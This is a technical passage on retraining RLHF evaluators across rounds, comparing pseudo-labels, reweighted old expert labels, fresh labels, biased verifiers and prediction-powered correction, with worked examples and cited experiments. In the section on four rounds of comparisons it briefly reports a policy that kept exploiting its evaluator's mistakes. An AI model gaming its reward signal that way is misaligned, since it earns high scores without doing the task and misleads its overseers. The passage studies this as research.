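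Expert labels remove this ambiguity. If a share p of the labels comes from experts, whose judgement is μ, and the rest from the previous evaluator, which has a bias of b, retraining follows the recursion from the previous section. For any p above zero, the only stable point is the experts' judgement plus the limit of the error, μ + b(1 − p)/p, and the factor 1 − p determines whether retraining converges. For paragraphs the factor is 0.64, so the evaluator approaches its stable point quickly. For numbered steps it is 1, so the evaluator would stay wherever it started if it had no bias, and has no stable point if it does.

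Several recent papers connect the two lines of research. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the policy and the reward model as players in a game, because the current policy generates the reward model's training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates performative stability to language models that train on generated text. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the outputs also change people's preferences, which then determine which outputs enter the next training set. If the company's staff get used to apologies, for example, μ itself changes.

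### Training on data from earlier rounds

Perdomo and colleagues retrain on the newest data alone. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) examine whether older data would help, using weighted combinations of the datasets from different rounds. Retraining on these combinations has the same stable points as retraining on the newest data, since all rounds would look alike once the model had stopped changing, so older data affects only the path to a stable point.

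Khorsandi and colleagues make somewhat different assumptions from Perdomo and colleagues. Under these assumptions, retraining on the newest data converges if a ratio similar to εβ/γ is below 1. Averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the threshold to 2/√3, or about 1.155. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove convergence results for longer averages, but two rounds gave the highest threshold.

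Old data help most when retraining overshoots. Suppose the evaluator overrates apologies by one point. The policy then apologises so often that experts tire of it, and the next evaluator underrates apologies by 1.1 points. If this repeats, the error grows in size each round, from 1 to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33. If each evaluator instead trains on the last two rounds in equal parts, the opposite errors partly cancel. The error goes from 1 and −1.1 to 0.06, 0.57 and −0.35, and eventually disappears.

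Averaging cannot cancel errors that drift in one direction. If each round multiplies the error by 1.1 without changing its sign, averaging two rounds only slows the growth from 10% to about 7% per round. Accumulation had the same limitation when the bias was consistent.

Old data can speed up retraining only by a limited amount. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, if each round of retraining on the newest data leaves at most 80% of the distance to the stable point, no weighting of old datasets can guarantee that less than about 40% remains after each round.

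Khorsandi and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with real loan data, in which rejected applicants could change some of their details. They measured how much a model's loss shifted when applicants reacted to the model. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this shift, especially early on. Adding more rounds reduced it further, but by less each time, while memory and training time grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Every dataset came with real default records, so the result supports keeping old expert labels more than old pseudo-labels.

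### The case for discarding old logs

When the data shifts steadily, training only on the newest logs can work far better than training on all of them at once. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier on labelled examples, then gave it unlabelled ones that changed gradually. Gradual self-training follows the replace rule and uses no human labels after the start. The classifier labels the next batch, a new classifier trains on that batch alone, and the process repeats.

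They tested it on artificial data from shifting normal distributions, on handwritten digits rotated from upright to 60 degrees, and on American yearbook photos from 1905 to 1973, where the task was to classify gender. The table shows accuracy on the final batch, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Yearbook photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled starting examples only | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
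| Self-training on the final batch | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all batches at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

A classifier trained only on upright digits still recognises most digits that are slightly rotated. After training on those, it recognises most digits rotated slightly further, and so on. If all the batches come at once, the first classifier has to label steeply rotated digits before it can recognise them.

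That comparison varies the order of labelling as well as the data rule. The company could label each batch when it arrives, as in gradual self-training, and still keep the older batches. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this version of accumulation. Their results show that the company shouldn't let an old evaluator label much newer drafts, but they don't show that keeping old logs with their original pseudo-labels does harm.

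Their theory is less encouraging than their experiments. They prove that one step of gradual self-training at most multiplies the loss by

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

apart from terms for finite data and for the best loss any classifier could reach. Here ρ is how far examples can move in one step and R is the limit on the size of the classifier's weights. The factor is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially. This can really happen. In one construction, a classifier with an initial loss of 0.01 has a loss of at least 0.16 after ten steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 0.2, the loss can reach 0.4 after four steps.

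*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) give a much tighter bound, in which errors add up instead of multiplying. Its main terms are the starting error, a sampling error and TΔ, the sum of the shifts from the first batch to the last, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the average shift per step. A consistent bias under replacement also grows linearly with the number of steps.

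Gradual self-training also needed regularisation. Without it, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8% in a separate set of runs. Regularisation can slowly erase minor qualities from an evaluator's scores when the drafts stay the same, but here it allowed the classifier to adapt.

Gradual self-training depends on intermediate examples. In another test, Kumar and colleagues used only nearly upright and steeply rotated digits, and increased the share of rotated ones by 5 percentage points per step. The method then reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from going straight to the final batch. The company's logs resemble this test if every reply is either in paragraphs or in steps and only the proportions change. If the policy first adds line breaks, then short lists and finally full instructions, its logs are more like the slowly rotating digits.

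Rotating an image of a 7 doesn't change its correct label, but experts may value an apology differently when it appears in a list of instructions. If they do, the evaluator cannot learn their new judgment from a sequence of pseudo-labels, however gradual.

### Reweighting old labels towards the current policy

The company could instead keep the old expert labels and change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss on each labelled pair by

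$$w(x,A,B) = \frac{\pi(A\mid x)\,\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)\,\pi_0(B\mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair. Pairs that the current policy would often write count more, and pairs that it has stopped writing count less. The experts' verdict doesn't affect the weight, because the method assumes they would judge the same pair in the same way whichever policy wrote it.

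With enough labels, this gives the evaluator the same target as expert labels on the current policy's drafts would. In the earlier example with three kinds of draft, once the policy stopped quoting the cancellation terms, comparisons with draft C would get a weight near zero, and the evaluator would rank A first, as the experts do.

The difficulty is that a few pairs may end up with most of the weight. Suppose 10% of the drafts that the experts saw were in numbered steps, compared with 80% now. A draft in steps then has a weight of 8, and a pair of them has a weight of 64. If the styles of the two drafts in a pair are independent, about 10 of the 1,000 pairs contain two drafts in steps, and these 10 receive 64% of the total weight. The reweighted set is about as informative as 24 equally weighted pairs.

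*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures this kind of coverage by the chi-squared distance between the policy's outputs and the reward model's training data. The distance is about 40.5 in the example, and dividing 1,000 by one plus the distance gives the 24 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the evaluator's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Because part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, a weight of 64 could require 4,096 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

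Training the policy on the evaluator's scores tends to produce extreme weights. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the penalised objective from the first section multiplies each draft's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where β is again the penalty strength. In the refund example, draft A scored 1.4 points more than draft B. At β = 0.05, the value in several of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, a fully optimised policy would increase the odds of A over B more than a trillionfold. The highest weights also go to the drafts that the old evaluator scored highest.

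Ackermann and colleagues keep the weights from becoming extreme by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a trillion into 1.03. They acknowledge that this brings back some of the original error. Their language-model experiments therefore test a very mild form of reweighting.

Those experiments used a large reward model in place of human experts, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the final policy. The table shows how often the reward model rated the policy's response above a reference response.

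| Policy and task | Ordinary RLHF | Evaluator retrained with pseudo-labels | Reweighted labels, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Reweighting beat pseudo-labelling in all four settings, but the pseudo-labels differed from the company's. The pseudo-labelling method grouped ten responses to each prompt by meaning and labelled a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. It therefore treated the policy's most common answer as its best.

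After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also start penalising the policy for moving away from its latest version instead of its original one. This change, rather than reweighting, produced most of the two-stage method's gain. In a single run with Pythia 1B, it alone raised the win rate from 59.6% with ordinary RLHF to 67.5%. The full two-stage method reached 68.6%, but the extra 1.1 points are less than the typical difference between repeated runs. A third stage reached 71.7%, so reweighting may help more over several rounds, but one run is weak evidence.

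Reweighting can't help where the old labels and the new drafts don't overlap. The company has only the 1,000 pairs that its first policy wrote, and in the original example none of them contains numbered steps, so the expert share for numbered steps stays at zero whatever weights the company gives its paragraph pairs. In theory there is always some overlap, because a language model gives every possible reply some probability, however small. But Kumar and colleagues note that even when two sets of data overlap, the ratio of their probabilities often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and replies can differ in many ways.

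## Fresh expert labels in each round

If the company's experts have never seen a reply in numbered steps, reweighting their old labels can't show how they would judge one. The company has to have them label drafts from the current policy. It can add these fresh labels to the evaluator's training data or use them to measure the evaluator's error and subtract it.

### Four rounds of new comparisons

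Wolf and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of training on fresh labels, using four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of humans. They then trained a new evaluator, starting each round from the same small base model (70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others). Finally, they reset the 410-million-parameter policy and trained it on the new evaluator's scores.

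They compared three rules for choosing the evaluator's training data. In round 4, the evaluator trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all 4,000 so far, or on a constant-size sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the four batches.

The outcome was the true reward, which here means the stand-in's score for the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence, the average of the log-ratio that the RLHF objective penalises, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Keeping all the comparisons did best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. The constant-size sample came second, slightly ahead of the latest batch alone. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the policy trained on the first evaluator fell below zero true reward, while the policies trained on retrained evaluators stayed positive under all three rules. (A Bradley–Terry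 score has no natural zero, so the gap between the policies is more informative than the minus sign.)

The results from the latest-only rule are the best evidence for fresh labels. Its round 4 evaluator was trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first evaluator, so more data can't explain its advantage. Unlike the first evaluator, it was trained on responses from a policy that had already been trained on an evaluator's scores.

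In the experiment, replacing the data also caused none of the harm seen in the model-collapse results. But every label was fresh and came from the stand-in, so no error could pass from one evaluator to the next through the labels. The result doesn't apply if the company replaces its data with logs that the evaluator has labelled.

Keeping everything also meant four times as much data. The constant-size sample had the same mixture of old and new comparisons as the full set, so it did worse because it was smaller. At equal size, the mixture did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and even that difference is uncertain because Wolf and colleagues had four runs of the latest-only rule and eight of the others. They didn't test a single batch of 4,000 comparisons collected in round 1, so the experiment can't show whether four small batches are better than one large one. The stand-in's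 standard also never changed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a human expert's old labels go out of date.

Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tested averaging the scores or weights of all the evaluators so far, as an alternative to storing old comparisons. With the small evaluators, this did not clearly improve on using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

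Fresh labels didn't repair a policy that had already learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. When the researchers continued training the policy from its latest weights instead of resetting it, it exploited the evaluator's mistakes again in round 2, and its average true reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4.

### Fixed and fresh real data in image generators

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared fixed and fresh real data by training series of image generators in which each model learned partly from its predecessors' images. Some series used the same real images in every generation, and others used new ones each time.

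A face generator retrained with a fixed set of real images produced worse and less varied images over the generations, though it declined more slowly than one trained only on synthetic images. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed real set only delays an "inevitable" decline, but their experiments can't establish that. In the face experiment, the synthetic images accumulated, so the share of real images fell with each generation. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the synthetic images didn't accumulate and quality still declined, but these ran for only about ten generations. An error that eventually levels off could still be rising at that point. With a consistent bias and a 10% expert share, it would have covered only about two thirds of the distance to its limit after ten rounds.

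*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) compares this finding with that of Bertrand and colleagues, whose loops with a frozen real set didn't collapse if the synthetic share was low enough. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes a frozen set or accumulation, which can make the decline level off at a quality no better than the first model's, from fresh real data, which can prevent the decline.

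The simplest experiment with fresh data has the same proportions as the company's loop. In each generation, Alemohammad and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to 100 new real examples and 900 synthetic ones. The error settled at the same level whether a series started with 100 real examples or 1,000. The same happened with images of digits, when each generation used 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones. The final error depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on how the model drew its samples, but not on the first model.

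An evaluator's early accidents should fade in the same way. Say that each batch of 1,000 expert labels misjudges apologies by chance, typically by g points in either direction. A frozen batch passes on its full error in every round. If the company uses a new batch each round at a 10% share, the errors partly cancel, and their combined effect settles at a typical size of

$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{2-p}} = g\,\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23\,g$$

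The company would need 19,000 labels to get the same reduction from a frozen set. But fresh labels do not reduce the effect of the consistent bias, which still pushes the error towards 9b, because that limit depends on the expert share, not on the age of the labels.

Alemohammad and colleagues also simulated how much synthetic data a model can train on, alongside fresh real data in each round, before it does worse than a model trained on the real data alone. When the model favoured its most typical outputs, that limit stopped rising as the amount of real data grew, so synthetic data was likely to help only when real data was scarce. When the model sampled without this preference, synthetic data always helped. The company's evaluator always gives its most probable verdict, which is an extreme form of the same preference.

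### A verifier with its own bias

Instead of writing new labels, someone could check the model's output and throw out what looks wrong. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that even imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse, in tests on news summaries and a matrix algebra problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where repeated retraining on the checked output leads when the verifier is biased.

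They return to linear regression, with true weights θ*. In each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and a new model trains on the accepted examples alone. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an example if the outcome is close enough to what θ_c predicts. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. Let Δₖ be the expected squared distance between θ_c and the model's weights after k rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of inputs,

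$$\Delta_k \le \rho^{2k}\,\Delta_0 + \text{noise}$$

where ρ is below 1 and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. So the model converges to θ_c, the verifier's opinion. The truth, θ*, doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter verifier gets the model there sooner but doesn't change the destination.

A verifier can therefore improve a model for several rounds and then make it worse. If an evaluator underrates apologies by 1 point, a verifier overrates them by 0.2, and each round removes 20% of the distance between them, the evaluator's error after k rounds is 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.8ᵏ. The error is almost zero in round 8, then climbs to 0.19 by round 20. If the evaluator had started with no error, the same verifier would only have made it worse.

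Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, fell to 21.2. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images reached 17.6. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In another test, a small language model improved at summarising news over 15 rounds and then levelled off. The verifier in that test compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the result doesn't show how a biased verifier affects a language model.

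The evaluator that assigns the pseudo-labels also decides which ones to keep, so the company's confidence filter is not a verifier in this sense. If a larger AI judge or the company's own experts did the checking, the evaluator would approach the checker's opinions, including any biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human labels contain biases, such as deference to apparent authority, and that judges trained on them inherit those biases. Fresh expert labels can keep an evaluator close to its experts' opinions, but they can't show that those opinions are right.

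### Correcting an average

Mixing labels dilutes the evaluator's bias, and a verifier gradually removes it. The company could also estimate the bias from its fresh labels and subtract it.

Suppose the company wants to know what share of the policy's current drafts its experts would pass as fit to send. The evaluator passes 80% of 10,000 logs. The company draws another 200 logs at random and has its experts check them. The evaluator passes 82% of these 200 and the experts pass 74%. The evaluator's pass rate on the checked logs is 8 points too high, so the corrected rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

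The experts' figure of 74% is also an unbiased estimate. But the 200 logs seem to be slightly better than average, since the evaluator passes 82% of them and 80% of the 10,000. The correction accounts for this two-point difference.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions, building on older techniques from survey sampling. For an average, the estimate is

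$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

Here f is the evaluator's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), Y is the expert's verdict, N is the number of unchecked logs and n the number of checked ones. If both groups are random samples of the same logs, the evaluator's average verdict has the same expected value in each. Call it E[f]. The expected value of the whole estimate is then

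$$E[f] - \big(E[f] - E[Y]\big) = E[Y]$$

The evaluator's verdicts cancel out, however biased they are. Neither N nor n appears in the result, so the ratio of expert labels to logs does not affect what the method estimates.

The ratio does affect the precision. To calculate it, the company needs to know how often the evaluator and the experts disagree. Suppose they disagree on 24 of the 200 logs, or 12%. The evaluator passes 20 drafts that the experts fail and fails 4 that they pass, which accounts for the difference of 8 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for this kind of pass/fail verdict. In terms of the disagreement rate D, the bias B and the evaluator's pass rate q, it is

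$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{D - B^2}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{N} = \frac{0.12 - 0.08^2}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000} = 0.000584$$

The standard error is the square root, about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 77%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, so the company would gain little by collecting more logs.

The next table compares the correction with pooling all expert and evaluator verdicts, assuming a true bias of 8 points and a disagreement rate of 12%.

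| Checked logs | Unchecked logs | Bias after pooling | Bias after correction | Standard error after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,000 | 6.7 points | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 10,000 | 7.8 points | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | 8.0 points | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7.3 points | 0 | 1.1 points |

More logs make the pooled average more biased and the corrected average slightly more precise.

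### When the correction isn't worth it

The correction replaces a bias with random error. If the evaluator's figure were only 1 point too high, correcting it with 200 checks would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the company would usually get a more accurate result by leaving the figure uncorrected.

Frequent disagreement is also a problem, even if the bias stays the same. The standard errors below are for 200 checks and a bias of 8 points.

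| Disagreement rate | Corrected rate | Experts' 200 verdicts alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 12% | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |

When the evaluator disagrees with experts 20% of the time, roughly as often as Airbnb's did on pairs, the 10,000 logs don't improve the estimate, and at 30% they make it worse. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically choosing a parameter λ that moves the estimate between the experts' average (λ = 0) and the full correction (λ = 1). In the example with 20% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives a rate of 73% and a standard error of 2.8 points.

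The symbol λ is easy to misread. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to survey answers simulated by language models, λ = 0 means the uncorrected predictions, so by the algebra above, λ = 0.5 would leave half of the bias in place.

Correcting the estimated pass rate doesn't change the evaluator's verdicts on individual drafts. The company now knows that its experts would pass about 72% of the drafts, but the evaluator still passes 80%, and the policy still trains on the evaluator's scores.

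Recent work with AI judges uses the method only to correct a reported number. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct measures of search quality for the bias of language-model judges. It adapts the method because people label single documents, while the measure applies to a whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

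### Correcting the training loss

To change the evaluator itself, the company can apply the same subtraction to the training loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, propose the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(\text{pseudo-label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} \ell(\text{pseudo-label}) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} \ell(\text{expert label})$$

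The old evaluator assigns a pseudo-label to every example, including those that experts checked. The first term is the average loss on all these pseudo-labels. The second subtracts the average loss on the pseudo-labels of the checked examples, and the third adds the loss on the experts' labels for those examples.

Ordinary pseudo-labelling has the same three terms, but divides the last two by N + n instead of n. Its expected loss is therefore a mixture, with weight p on the expert labels and 1 − p on the pseudo-labels, where p = n/(N + n) is the expert share. This mixture produces the limit of 9b. With the new weights, the first two terms cancel on average, leaving only the expected loss on expert labels. This loss doesn't depend on p, so bias no longer carries over from one evaluator to the next. If the pseudo-labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel instead, and the evaluator learns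 from all N + n examples.

For a Bradley–Terry evaluator, the correction takes a simple form. Let z be the score gap between drafts A and B. Let f be 1 if the old evaluator prefers A and 0 if it prefers B, and let y be the same for the expert. The last two terms then reduce to the average of

$$(f - y)\,z$$

over the checked pairs. Pairs on which the two agree contribute nothing. If the old evaluator chose A and the expert chose B, the term is z, and training lowers A's score relative to B's.

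This form also shows that in a large network that can fit each pair separately, z for a disputed pair can fall without limit. Each one-point increase in the gap lowers the loss by 1/n through the correction, while the pseudo-label on the same pair raises it by only about 1/(N + n), so the total loss has no minimum. Zhu and colleagues found direct training on their loss unstable, though they don't give this explanation. They phase in the correction gradually during training.

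The number of expert labels also limits precision. The correction protects the training target, but unless the pseudo-labels are accurate, the error bound shrinks only at the rate √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of expert labels. Training on the expert labels alone gives the same rate.

The tests are on images. With 20% of the labels on a set of 100 image classes, the corrected loss beat ordinary pseudo-labelling by 5.5 percentage points. On a smaller version of the set, it ranged from 0.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. For detecting objects around a car, average precision rose from 11.6% to 12.3% with a sixteenth of the labels but fell from 28.4% to 27.5% with a quarter of them. Each test covers a single round, so they don't test whether the method stops a bias from building up over ten rounds.

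### Why the correction needs fresh labels

Both methods assume that the old evaluator doesn't depend on the checked drafts and their expert labels, for example because it was trained on other data. Training an evaluator on a frozen set breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, an evaluator that has memorised all 1,000 labels agrees with the experts on every checked pair, so the measured bias is zero and the correction changes nothing, however wrong the evaluator is about the logs.

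Fresh labels solve this through the order of events. The old evaluator finishes training before the policy writes the new drafts, so it can't have seen the experts' verdicts on them. The company can first use a fresh label to measure the old evaluator's error, and then use it to train the next evaluator. (A company with only one batch could hold back part of it, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.)

The drafts that experts label must also be a random sample of the current logs. If the experts label only drafts written in paragraphs, they measure the evaluator's bias on paragraphs, and the company would subtract the wrong amount from the evaluator's verdicts on numbered steps.

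Deliberately choosing which drafts people label can still be a good way to train. *RLTHF* (2025) retrains a reward model over five rounds and directs human labels to selected cases in each. By the fifth, the reward model's scores and accuracy are close to those from full human labelling. But if people see mainly the cases the model is likely to get wrong, the rate at which they disagree with it overstates its error on ordinary cases, so their labels need weighting before they go into the correction.

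The company can check some kinds of draft more often and still correct its estimates if it records how likely each draft was to be chosen. Only 3% of its questions involve a threat of legal action, so 200 random checks would include about six, and the standard error for that group would be around 14 points. The company could instead check 50 such drafts and 150 others, then weight the two groups by their true shares of 3% and 97%. If the disagreement rate and bias are the same in both groups, the standard error for legal threats falls to about 5 points, while the overall standard error rises only from 2.4 to 2.7. This also raises the share of expert labels among legal threats in the next training set. Zhu and colleagues give a version of their loss for samples with different distributions, but their formula divides by the ratio of the two distributions where it should multiply.

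### Dividing a label budget between rounds

Little research addresses how to spread a fixed number of labels over many rounds. The closest study is *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which divides a budget between training a policy to imitate good answers and then training it with reinforcement learning. Many divisions came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range widened with larger models. The paper leaves schedules with more than two stages to future work.

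The company can use the calculation for the expert share to compare some options. Suppose it can afford 10,000 expert labels over ten rounds, adds 9,000 new logs per round, and keeps only the newest logs in the training set. The error figures assume that the mix of drafts stays the same.

| Use of the 10,000 labels | Error in round 1 | Error in round 4 | Error in round 10 | Expert labels on round 10's drafts |
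| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in round 1, then frozen | 0.5b | 0.9b | 0.9b | 0 |
| 1,000 per round, keep all | 0.9b | 2.0b | 1.0b | 1,000 |
| 1,000 per round, keep the newest | 0.9b | 3.1b | 5.9b | 1,000 |
| 1,000 per round, corrected loss | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average | 1,000 |

Buying all the expert labels at the start keeps the expert share at 53%, which gives the lowest error of the three ordinary mixtures, but it fails if the policy starts writing in a new style. Buying 1,000 labels per round and keeping them all is nearly as good by round 10 and covers each new style as it appears. Discarding the older labels is much worse and costs the company the same. The corrected loss removes the bias in every round but adds random error, which is larger with 1,000 labels than with 10,000.

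If the company uses its labels for correction, an even split across rounds is a sensible default. The random part of the variance is proportional to 1/n, so moving labels from one round to another raises the variance in the first more than it lowers it in the second. Small departures from an even split hardly matter, however. With 150 checks in half of the rounds and 250 in the rest, the typical standard error is only about 3% higher than with 200 in each. The company can therefore collect more labels just after a substantial policy change and fewer when little has changed.

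Combining checks from several rounds can also help, as long as the evaluator's bias doesn't change too quickly. With 200 checks per round and 12% disagreement, one round measures the bias to within about 2.4 points. If the bias moves by 1 point per round, averaging the last three rounds is best. The average lags the current bias by 1 point, but the typical total error drops to 1.7 points. If the bias moves by 5 points per round, the latest 200 checks alone are more accurate than any average. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues was the most favourable case for keeping old checks, because the labeller never changed and the checks stayed fully valid.
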